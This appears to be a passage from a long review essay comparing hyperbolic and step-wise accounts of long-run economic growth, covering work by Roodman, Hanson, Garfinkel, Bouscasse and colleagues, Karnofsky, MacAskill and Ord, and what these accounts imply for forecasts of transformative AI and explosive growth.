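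Roodman argues that growth could still explode even if ideas are getting harder to find, because a richer world can spend more on looking for them. He uses a number, φ, to describe how existing technology affects further progress. It is zero if existing technology neither helps nor hinders progress, and negative if it hinders it. American data since 1930 suggest a φ of about −3, which means that progress has become much harder, but in Roodman's example the explosive tendency survives as long as φ is above −9.

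### People no longer close the loop

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, at first shared the view that economic theory favoured the accelerating model, but changed his mind after studying it. He came to prefer another family of models, like the one Jones used to simulate the Industrial Revolution. In these models ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. They can explain both the acceleration before about 1900 and the steadier growth since.

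Roodman's model differs from the others mainly in assuming that higher output leads to more people, as it did for most of history. Davidson points out that this has not been true in the leading economies since about 1880, when fertility began to fall even as incomes rose. He therefore trusts the other models by default, and would switch to Roodman's only if something made the number of minds depend on output again.

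Strictly speaking, an economy in Roodman's framework can explode even if population stays constant, but Davidson notes that this takes more extreme assumptions. We can see how much more extreme from Roodman's own condition for an explosion. Let S be the combined importance in production of all the inputs, apart from technology, that people can increase by investing output in them. The explosive tendency survives roughly as long as

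φ > −S / (1 − S)

In Roodman's example, capital, people and skills each have a weight of 0.3, and fixed natural resources have the remaining 0.1, so S is 0.9 and his limit is −9. If higher output no longer produces more people, S falls to 0.6 and the limit becomes −1.5. The American estimate of −3 is below that limit, so the economy no longer explodes. The weights are illustrative, and the estimate of φ comes from one country. But the calculation shows that Roodman's answer about ideas getting harder to find depends heavily on the now-broken link between output and population.

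Davidson also objects to using the model's predictions as an outside view. The model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was about 7 per cent, but the most advanced economies had recently been growing by about 2 per cent. Growth would have to double 1.8 times to rise from 2 to 7 per cent, and another 1.8 times to reach 24 per cent, so the model in effect assumes that we are already halfway to explosive growth. The half it skips is also the slower one, because each doubling of the growth rate on a hyperbola takes less time than the one before.

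To see how much this matters, he adjusted the model to start from more realistic growth rates and checked when growth would first reach 30 per cent a year.

| Growth rate in 2020 | Median year when growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 7% (original model) | 2043 |
| 3.5% (world average over the previous 20 years) | about 2075 |
| 2% (most advanced economies) | 2110 or later |

For the next few decades, Davidson would give the adjusted versions more weight than the original. He doesn't claim that they are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. Giving them more weight seems right, particularly now that growth has stayed far below 7 per cent for seven more years.

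### What follows for AI

The model contains a single quantity, gross world product, and does not represent computers or intelligence. It implies that growth will soon become explosive if the long-run pattern continues. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth, but he also thinks that the curve could be a sign of general instability, and that output might collapse instead, for instance if the economy used up natural resources it depends on.

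Some people have nevertheless used the model to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* converts the blow-up date of 2047 into a median date of 2037 for such AI. The reasoning is that growth will explode, only AI could cause this, and AI must therefore arrive shortly before. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* makes a similar calculation but advises against using the model for prediction. It recommends using the model instead to answer people who dismiss transformative AI because nothing like it has ever happened.

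It is reasonable to use the historical record to argue that growth could rise greatly again, because it has done so before. The record is much weaker support for a specific date. Davidson observes that the same reasoning would have misled people for decades, because the predicted date of the explosion kept moving later. His more basic objection concerns the loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. The model assumes this loop is already running. If AI will restart it, the model can't predict when AI will arrive, because it already includes AI's effect.

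The model could become relevant again if AI restored the link from wealth to researchers, as Alexander suggested. But Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the scale effect is based on a period when new researchers took about twenty years to grow up. An AI system can be copied in far less time, and running one may cost much more or much less than feeding a person, so growth driven by such systems could accelerate at a very different rate.

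## Growth in separate steps, from farming to industry

Roodman's smoothly accelerating curve describes world output far better than a constant growth rate does, but he didn't test it against its main rival. In that view, growth stayed roughly steady for thousands of years at a time and jumped only twice, with farming and with industry. If that view is right, there is no smooth curve to extend to a date when output becomes infinite, and a third jump may or may not follow.

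### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) turned this view into a formula he could fit to data, which he believed nobody had done before. His May 2000 revision used 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Most came from De Long, whose series Roodman later tried. For the time before farming, Hanson substituted newer estimates, based partly on genetics, that start with about 10,000 people.

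Hanson's simplest model adds several exponentials. Each one stands for a way of making a living that grows at its own constant rate. The slowest dominates at first because it is the largest, but a faster one eventually overtakes it, however small it starts. Four exponentials matched the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. But one of them, which doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious interpretation. He thought the model needed it to fit the data only because growth sped up more gradually in those years than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

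He therefore preferred a formula in which a transition can be fast or slow. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The growth rate of the total is always an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is large, the weights shift suddenly once y overtakes x. If a is close to zero, they shift slowly even when y is growing much faster. Hanson interprets a as a sign of how the two modes affect each other. Farmers and hunters compete for the same land, so the transition between them is sharp. Farming and industry help each other, because better farming frees workers for factories, and industrial technology often improves farms. This makes the transition from farming to industry gradual.

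With this formula, three modes were enough, and the average error fell to 1.7 per cent. The table also includes the growth of animal brains, which Hanson added as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (of brain size) | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
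| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far | about 145 times |

The best-fitting hyperbola had a blow-up date of 2004 and an average error of 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for Hanson's formula. The difference is big, but the comparison was uneven because Hanson's formula has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each mode, and two values of a), whereas a simple hyperbola has two or three. His hyperbola also lacked the lasting shocks that Roodman later added. The difference in error means little for ancient times, when the estimates themselves could easily be wrong by half.

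The same series can also support the smooth reading. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a version of De Long's figures and finds a scale effect B between 0.5 and 0.75. Extrapolating from growth between the years 0 and 500 gives a blow-up date between 1700 and 2000. Growth from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. Unlike Kelly's mirage, the projected date stays within a few centuries over this long period, although actual growth then fell well behind the trend.

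Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is the pace that growth eventually approaches in his preferred model. The world economy has never doubled that fast. In the model, the transition to industry is only half complete in 2020, so growth then should be midway between the rates of farming and industry, or about 5.7 per cent a year. This implies that output grew by about 48 per cent between 2019 and 2026, but it grew by about 23 per cent. De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, but adding a similar allowance would raise the actual figure only to about 29 per cent. Hanson's preferred model has therefore overestimated recent growth, as Roodman's has.

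Hanson tested his models out of sample by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. This is a very good forecast, although he chose the number of exponentials knowing what had happened in the twentieth century. His preferred formula did worse, predicting 22-fold growth, because it put the transition to industry around 2060. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was almost the same as with the full data, and he concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than the dates of transitions.

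Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not begin earlier is that a new mode needs an economy above a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode then starts as a small sector growing at its own rapid pace inside the old economy. Science is a possible example, as the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. The whole economy later reached roughly the same pace, which Hanson took as weak evidence that specialised knowledge drives the industrial mode.

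### From two transitions to a third

Hanson then asked what the next transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time by the past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The close agreement is less impressive than it seems, because one of the three speed-ups compares human output with the size of animal brains, which is a different quantity. The pattern therefore rests on only two transitions. The estimate also depends on the formula, since the same method applied to the sum of four exponentials gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

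The date of the next growth mode is even harder to predict. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper, and his model has industry overtaking farming in 2020, so the industrial mode would have ended before it began to dominate. He got 2072 by using the 16 doublings of brain size instead. Counting only how much each mode grew while it was dominant gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. With so few cases and so many ways of counting, the method supports little more than his general conclusion that a dramatic change within a century is likely if the pattern holds.

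To show how abrupt such a change could be, Hanson gave an example in which the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and first has a noticeable effect in 2041. In 2040, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its usual value, too little for statisticians to detect. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson's forecasts have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, Hanson (1998) used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put the change about a century and a half away. In the abstract of another version of the growth-modes paper, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles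 in days.

Hanson's later predictions put the doubling time at about a month. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a blog post, he predicted that within a century or so the economy would move, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster. One reader thought this was not much of a prediction, because most people who had read it would be dead even if growth did jump in 2130. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson gave the same speed for an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains that factories could produce as fast as they were needed. This at least offers a mechanism for faster growth, since the time it takes to raise people limits growth today. However, in the original paper he cited formal models of computers replacing human labour in which the doubling time fell to about a year, or possibly much less. The expectation of weeks comes from the historical pattern,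 not from those models.

The same blog post also tested the idea against archaeological evidence. Hanson's view implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cited evidence that people in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many features of later villages. These findings count against a sudden revolution, but they would also be expected if growth had followed a single hyperbola. They are also hard to reconcile with his own earlier fit, in which the growth rate completed most of its rise from the hunting to the farming level in about 2,400 years rather than 95,000.

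In Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests* (September 2016), Hanson described three ages of steady growth, with each transition taking less than one doubling time of the previous age. More recently, he has worried that growth could slow instead of speeding up. In *Robin Hanson on cultural evolution*, he says he noticed that, in standard growth theory, innovation stops if population declines. If fertility stays low, the industrial age could therefore end without a faster-growing one replacing it.

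### Garfinkel's review

The economy grows faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the two accounts differ on how growth changed between the start of farming and about 1500. In Roodman's data, output rose about 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500, so with his B of 0.55 the growth rate should have doubled. On Hanson's account, it should hardly have changed until industry appeared. The Industrial Revolution was either the steep part of a long acceleration or a one-off transition, a single lasting rise in growth that did not continue an earlier trend.

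In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested Kremer's claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy. For this middle period, he examined the population figures Kremer had used, along with genetic and archaeological data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

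Taking the figures at face value, Garfinkel estimated B from population growth since 10,000 BC, adding one data point at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the estimate ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) but excludes Kremer's value of 1. Giving longer periods more weight made B significantly positive for most of the time, but only because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that period, the acceleration again appeared only around the Industrial Revolution.

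He also explained why fitting the whole record, as Kremer did, cannot show whether growth rose gradually or in steps. If growth had been zero before 1700 and a steady 2 per cent afterwards, the fit would still show growth rising with population, because population was larger after 1700, even though growth had jumped once and was otherwise constant.

Garfinkel concluded that a one-off transition fits at least as well as a long hyperbola, and that we know very little about growth before modern times. He leans towards a transition, mainly because of how historians describe it. Before industry, people got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, burning them or feeding them to animals, and land limited the supply. Coal removed this limit. Garfinkel cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal together made it profitable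 to invent labour-saving machines.

Geography also counts against the idea that population was the main cause. China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet most of the key inventions came from Britain. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, but Garfinkel attributes this largely to new markets and to American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. Chinese incomes fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, according to one set of estimates.

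### How much the ancient figures can bear

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), though Hanson and Roodman take some of it indirectly, through De Long and Maddison. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones got their numbers. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for the general public. He and Jones admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

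Their figures for Burma go back to 400 BC, but their only evidence was one publication based on a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. They gave about a third of all countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They often seem to have guessed a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so using their figures to measure economic growth is partly circular.

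The world total for the year 1 is the most troubling case because the dispute depends so heavily on it. Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones explaining that their figure, 100 million below the one for the year 1000, better fits the "exponentially rising curve" on which they thought everyone agreed. The calculation below shows how much this choice matters. The first row uses the figures in Roodman's series, and the second adds 100 million to the total for the year 1, bringing it to about the level of the year 1000.

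| World population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 268 million | 0.042% | 0.033% |

With the lower figure, growth sped up after the year 1, as the hyperbola requires, but with the higher one it slowed down. The apparent acceleration between farming and industry therefore depends on the lower figure, which its authors chose partly because it made a smooth curve.

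Agreement between sources does little to show that the estimates are accurate. The US Census Bureau lists the atlas alongside other estimates that give similar world totals, but McEvedy and Jones said they had largely made their totals agree with earlier work. Maddison revised 23 per cent of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40 per cent of those for 1500, so he kept most of their guesses. These problems remove evidence for the hyperbola but provide no evidence that growth was steady instead. They cast as much doubt on Hanson's close fit as on Kremer's.

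Archaeologists can estimate population without such guesses by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones. More people leave more remains, although researchers must correct for the loss of older material. Garfinkel found that many of these regional studies show a burst of growth within a few thousand years, often followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers usually attribute the burst to intensive farming. This pattern looks more like a step than a steadily rising curve. Population grew about as fast during these bursts as it did between the years 1 and 1500, according to the usual estimates for that period.

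But when people settle down, they also change what they build, burn and bury, so an increase in remains may not reflect an equal increase in people. Garfinkel gave a probability of about one third that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence on the dispute. He worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis, which Alex Lintz was then attempting. The genetic data were even less useful, because geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which can fall while the real population grows, for instance when one group of farmers wipes out its neighbours and spreads into their land.

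### Christiano and Roodman reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had commented on a draft, replied below Garfinkel's review. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use, but denied that this favoured separate steps. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit more shapes, so a good fit is weaker evidence for that model. He also thought that people take the step model seriously only because traditional accounts describe two revolutions. If these accounts are unreliable, he argued, they can't be a reason to start with the step model.

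The first objection is a good one against Hanson's formula, which has eight numbers. It is weaker against Garfinkel's simpler claim, because a single jump since farming began needs only a starting size, two growth rates and a date, about as many numbers as Roodman's model. Garfinkel answered the second objection by saying that historians draw on much more than estimates of output, though he admitted that their evidence is also far from good and that they disagree with one another.

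Christiano's best evidence comes from after 1500, when the data are better. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he uses De Long's figures to list how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in 1570 took 600 years. The next ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975, and then the acceleration stopped. If a slow exponential had simply given way to a fast one, we would expect fewer intermediate values. Hanson uses a low value of *a* to produce these intermediate values, but this describes the gradual rise without explaining it.

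Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce intermediate values, especially as industry spread to different countries at different times. Crops from the Americas also raised population in this period, an accident of geography that has little to do with any long-run trend. This reply is fair, but a theory of separate steps excludes very little if a step can last 300 years and take any shape.

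Christiano also offered an argument that doesn't need exact ancient figures. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times before the year 0. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up at some point. He conceded that if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. This argument, too, therefore depends on the population in the year 0.

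Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less about China than they seemed to. Garfinkel reported a near-consensus among historians that China was not close to industrialising in 1800. Christiano replied that, even if this were true, China could still have had a good chance of industrialising within another 500 or 1,000 years. A random delay of 500 years is normal in models like Roodman's. Historians who explain why industry began in Britain around 1800 may be explaining a fluctuation around the trend, so both accounts could be right.

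Roodman objected that Garfinkel had spent too much effort on whether B equals 1, since any value above zero leads to a blow-up. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. His upper limit of about 0.5 rules out Kremer's hyperbola but is very close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. We can't tell from the old population data whether growth accelerated moderately or not at all.

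Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in this debate says what would count as a bad fit. Any curve matches the data if we attribute whatever it misses to chance. A proper test specifies how the errors should behave and then checks them, as Kremer did. No one has fully tested the idea of separate steps this way. Roodman's own model does badly on such a test because its errors run in one direction for long stretches, and he accepted that growth may be better described as episodic.

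He denied, however, that growth in episodes rules out a singularity. Hanson stopped after one more transition, but we can continue the pattern. If each mode lasts for nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before, a mode that doubles every two weeks lasts 18 weeks, the next lasts 20 hours, and the one after that lasts eight minutes. All the remaining modes together take seconds, so infinitely many modes fit into about 18 weeks. Hanson considered an infinite series unreasonable and expected physical limits to intervene. But the same limits would also stop hyperbolic growth, so they give no reason to prefer one model to the other.

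The choice matters more for how soon we should expect a change. If growth is hyperbolic, faster growth brings the next acceleration sooner. If it rose in two separate steps, we have only two examples and little idea of what sets the interval between steps. Garfinkel still thought that counting past jumps gives better than even odds of at least one more. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Davidson similarly argues that someone who trusts neither model should not rule out another rise, since growth has risen greatly before and 120 years of steady growth are not enough to exclude it.

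### When growth began in England

England has far better records than the world as a whole, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to measure productivity, meaning how much people produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025. Their method starts from the fact that, on a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages. In its simplest form,

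log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The Black Death of 1348 killed enough people to show how strongly wages respond to population, a response measured by α. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave an α of 0.70, so a 10 per cent fall in population raises wages by about 7 per cent. Any change in wages that population does not explain must then come from productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. There was hardly any lasting improvement in productivity over those three centuries. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, whereas earlier wages had fallen as the population grew.

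Bouscasse and colleagues estimate in their full model that productivity did not grow from 1250 until about 1600, then grew by 2 per cent per decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth most likely began in 1600, although their simpler model gives a 27 per cent probability that it began after 1680. They attribute much of the faster growth of output during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, as steam power replaced energy from plants and animals. This agrees well with Garfinkel's point about coal.

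The result counts against the idea that everything changed around 1800, but it is weaker evidence against a smooth curve than it seems. The model allows productivity growth to change only twice, once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800 and once in 1810, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as steps. In the simpler version, which ignores capital and the changing role of land, the acceleration looks more gradual, with growth per decade of 3.2 per cent from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 per cent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810.

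The estimate of zero is also consistent with Kremer's slow growth. His world population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4 per cent per decade between 1200 and 1500. The simpler model's range for England before 1600 is −1 to 2 per cent, so growth that slow could not be detected even in some of the best records available. Specialists also disagree about the later period. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 96 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows almost no gain from the fifteenth century to the mid-nineteenth.

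England's history also need not resemble the world's. In a discussion of Garfinkel's review, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that an invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of the industry that uses it. A major improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most people farmed. Inventors could therefore have been getting steadily better for centuries before output jumped, without any sudden increase in invention.

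### Data that would separate the two accounts

The most useful evidence would be reliable growth rates for several large regions between about 5000 BC and AD 1500. If growth rates rose steadily with population in most of them, that would fit the long hyperbola and contradict Hanson's farming mode. If each region had a burst when farming arrived and then grew at a constant rate or stagnated, the steps would be real. The regional bursts in the radiocarbon record are suggestive, but researchers would have to show that the number of remains tracks the number of people even when a society changes how it lives. They would also need to date the arrival of intensive farming independently of the bursts. Garfinkel was unsure whether archaeologists had sometimes identified it from the burst itself.

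China is the best place to look for written evidence. Christiano considered its population series the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that might be informative on its own, and Guinnane cites a historian who thinks McEvedy and Jones overlooked usable Chinese sources. Economists could repeat the English calculation with wage and population records from other countries, preferably using a version that lets productivity growth change gradually. Christiano said it would count against his own view if the number of hunters before farming was not growing at all, rather than growing very slowly, because farming would then have started something new instead of speeding up an existing process.

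A future acceleration would also provide a test. On Hanson's account, a small part of the economy should already be growing at close to the new rate while world growth still looks normal. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add at least five percentage points to annual growth, and at least ten a year or two later.

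## Whether the present is already a period of transition

The figures for ancient population may never be good enough to show whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes an argument that depends little on them. He thinks the growth of the last two centuries is abnormal and can't continue for long, even if history was not heading towards any particular outcome. If he is right, a sceptic who expects the future to resemble the recent past is also predicting something strange.

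### Why growth at today's pace must end

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, about the recent pace in the richest countries. It would then double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would have multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, so each atom would have to support at least three economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch more atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, because nothing travels faster than light and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. People have already been farming for longer than 8,200 years.

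The limits come sooner if energy use grows too. The physics blog Do the Math assumes growth of 2.3 per cent a year, which multiplies energy use by about ten every century. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so Earth's surface would eventually become too hot, as Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* explains. The last two rows of the table give Karnofsky's figures for much faster growth.

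| What grows | Limit | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, by 2.3% a year | Water boils at the Earth's surface | a little over 400 years |
| Energy use, by 2.3% a year | Entire output of the Sun | 1,350 years |
| Energy use, by 2.3% a year | Output of all the stars in the galaxy | about 2,500 years |
| World economy, by 2% a year | Three of today's economies per atom | 8,200 years |
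| World economy, doubling every year | More of today's economies than atoms | at most 250 years |
| World economy, doubling every month | More of today's economies than atoms | at most 20 years |

The energy limits matter less if an economy can grow without using more energy. MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the American economy grew by about half over twenty years while its energy consumption stayed flat. But efficiency can't improve forever, so this only postpones the limits.

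### Whether value needs atoms

Hanson had made a similar calculation in *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Slower growth would only delay the problem, since even an economy that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3010 in a million years.

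Hanson was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked on Econlib (2009) why growth couldn't continue forever in simulated worlds. Caplan argued that economics is about value, and that people who enjoy virtual goods as much as real ones don't need more atoms to become richer.

Hanson replied with a gamble, assuming that satisfaction rises with the square root of income, so that someone with four times the income is twice as satisfied. A person at subsistence level could either receive twenty times their income for certain, which would make them about 4.5 times as satisfied, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times their income if every die came up 1. Winning would multiply their satisfaction by 10^70, and the chance of winning is 1 in 10^69, so the gamble would multiply it by about 10 on average and they should take it. Hanson could not imagine any experience good enough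 to justify such a choice.

This reply assumes that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. If it rises only with the logarithm, a common assumption in economics, an income of 10^140 times subsistence is only about a hundred times as good as an income of twenty times subsistence. Refusing the gamble would then be sensible and would not show that such incomes are impossible. In a second post on Econlib, Caplan imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a god inside a virtual reality machine, and asked why that person's standard of living was not infinite. Hanson replied by asking whether the person would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god.

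To make the numbers easier to imagine, Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, supposes, absurdly, that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then replaces every atom in the galaxy with a person living a year made up entirely of such seconds. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach this value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

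Karnofsky grants that this is not a proof. There are vastly more ways to arrange a galaxy's atoms than there are atoms, and no law of physics limits how much people may value an arrangement. He also assumes that 2 per cent growth means 2 per cent more of whatever makes output valuable, which official statistics may not measure. Still, anyone who expects such growth to last for 10,000 years needs a better reason than a trend of about two centuries.

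### From an unusual period to a Singularity

Karnofsky lists three ways the present period could end: growth could explode until it reaches the limits, it could slow down and stop, or a catastrophe could destroy the economy. The limits rule out only a fourth possibility, that growth continues as it is for thousands of years. If today's growth must end within the next 82 centuries and we know nothing else, the chance that it ends in the next hundred years is about 1.2 per cent. With the energy limit of 2,500 years, the chance is 4 per cent. These figures cover all three endings, so the chance of an explosion is lower.

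Stagnation would be enough to keep the economy within the limits, and it could happen too gradually for anyone to notice a turning point. If the growth rate started at 2 per cent a year and halved every century, the economy would level off at about 18 times its present size. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses Hanson's calculation to argue for this kind of future, with growth close to zero. MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the richest countries is already slowing, and demographic forecasts under which it could fall to near or below zero by the end of the century.

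Karnofsky considers stagnation less likely than an explosion because the long-run record shows growth speeding up, a claim he bases on Roodman's curve. He therefore depends on the disputed ancient figures when he moves from arguing that the present period is unusual to arguing that a Singularity is approaching.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says past data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled it out, he would turn to Hanson's separate growth modes, which also suggest a dramatic speed-up within about a century. He admits that the modes may not follow a pattern. He would still think his conclusions were about right, but the arguments for them would be "some amount weaker".

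That seems too mild for his forecast, since two transitions are very little evidence for the date of a third. It is fair for two other parts of his case. Economic models in which machines take over both production and research predict explosive growth whatever happened in antiquity, and past jumps in growth are reason enough not to dismiss another, as Davidson also argued.

Karnofsky thinks science and technology show the same abnormality. In Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which starts four million years ago, 553 of the 654 pages cover the period after 1500. Karnofsky acknowledges that such books may favour recent events. But Schmidhuber's memory rule, which gives equal space to each doubling of age, would put only 30 to 40 per cent of the pages after 1500, compared with the actual 85 per cent. Forgetting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the high share, although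 better records of recent discoveries may account for part of the difference.

### How improbable a special time is

MacAskill objects more generally to claims that the present is special. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", and MacAskill argued against this idea in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) and in his 2020 paper. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it for later.

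Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the goals of the first superhuman AI could determine the whole future of civilisation. If that AI arrives soon, people alive today may have more influence than almost anyone who will ever live. MacAskill argues that anyone who finds such influence too hard to believe has to doubt Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account.

He starts from the principle that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity spreads to other stars, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and the chance of being among the million most influential is

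10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

Even with only a hundred trillion people, the chance is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence that would be ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, that ratio is about three.

MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we conclude that we live at the most important moment ever, the most likely explanation is that we made a mistake, especially as people notice the events of their own time more than those of other times. Li Si made a similar claim in ancient China, when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

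Below MacAskill's 2019 post, Ord replied that the random draw is the wrong place to start. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once, and an early one prevents any later one. Our starting probabilities should therefore favour early times. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is

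1 / (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord would rather count lives than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. He slightly prefers another version of the rule that halves both figures.

An example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose civilisation lasts 1,000 centuries, we live in the tenth, and we know that none of the first nine was the decisive one. We then find evidence that is 100 times as likely if our century is the decisive one as if it isn't.

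| Starting assumption | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| All centuries equally likely | 0.1% | 9% |
| Laplace's rule | 9% | 91% |
| Equal trust in both at the outset | 0.9% | 48% |
| All remaining centuries equally likely, but a 10% chance that this one is the last | 10% | 92% |

The same evidence leaves one person doubtful and another nearly certain. Laplace's rule gave a 90 per cent chance that the decisive century had already come, so the nine uneventful centuries in the third row count against it. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly noted that rules like Ord's lead us to expect great events in real history much sooner than they came.

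The last row follows an objection in Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the most influential million of them is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. A small chance of a short future accounts for most of that average. Mogensen calculates that a 10 per cent chance of the present generation being the last makes the starting probability at least ten trillion times as high as MacAskill's one in a million trillion. MacAskill avoids this by defining his claim to include a vast future, but Parfit and others think the present is important because humanity might not survive it.

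MacAskill replied to Ord that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person in all of history. In a world known to contain three people, the chances that each of them is the most influential should add up to 1, but the rule gives

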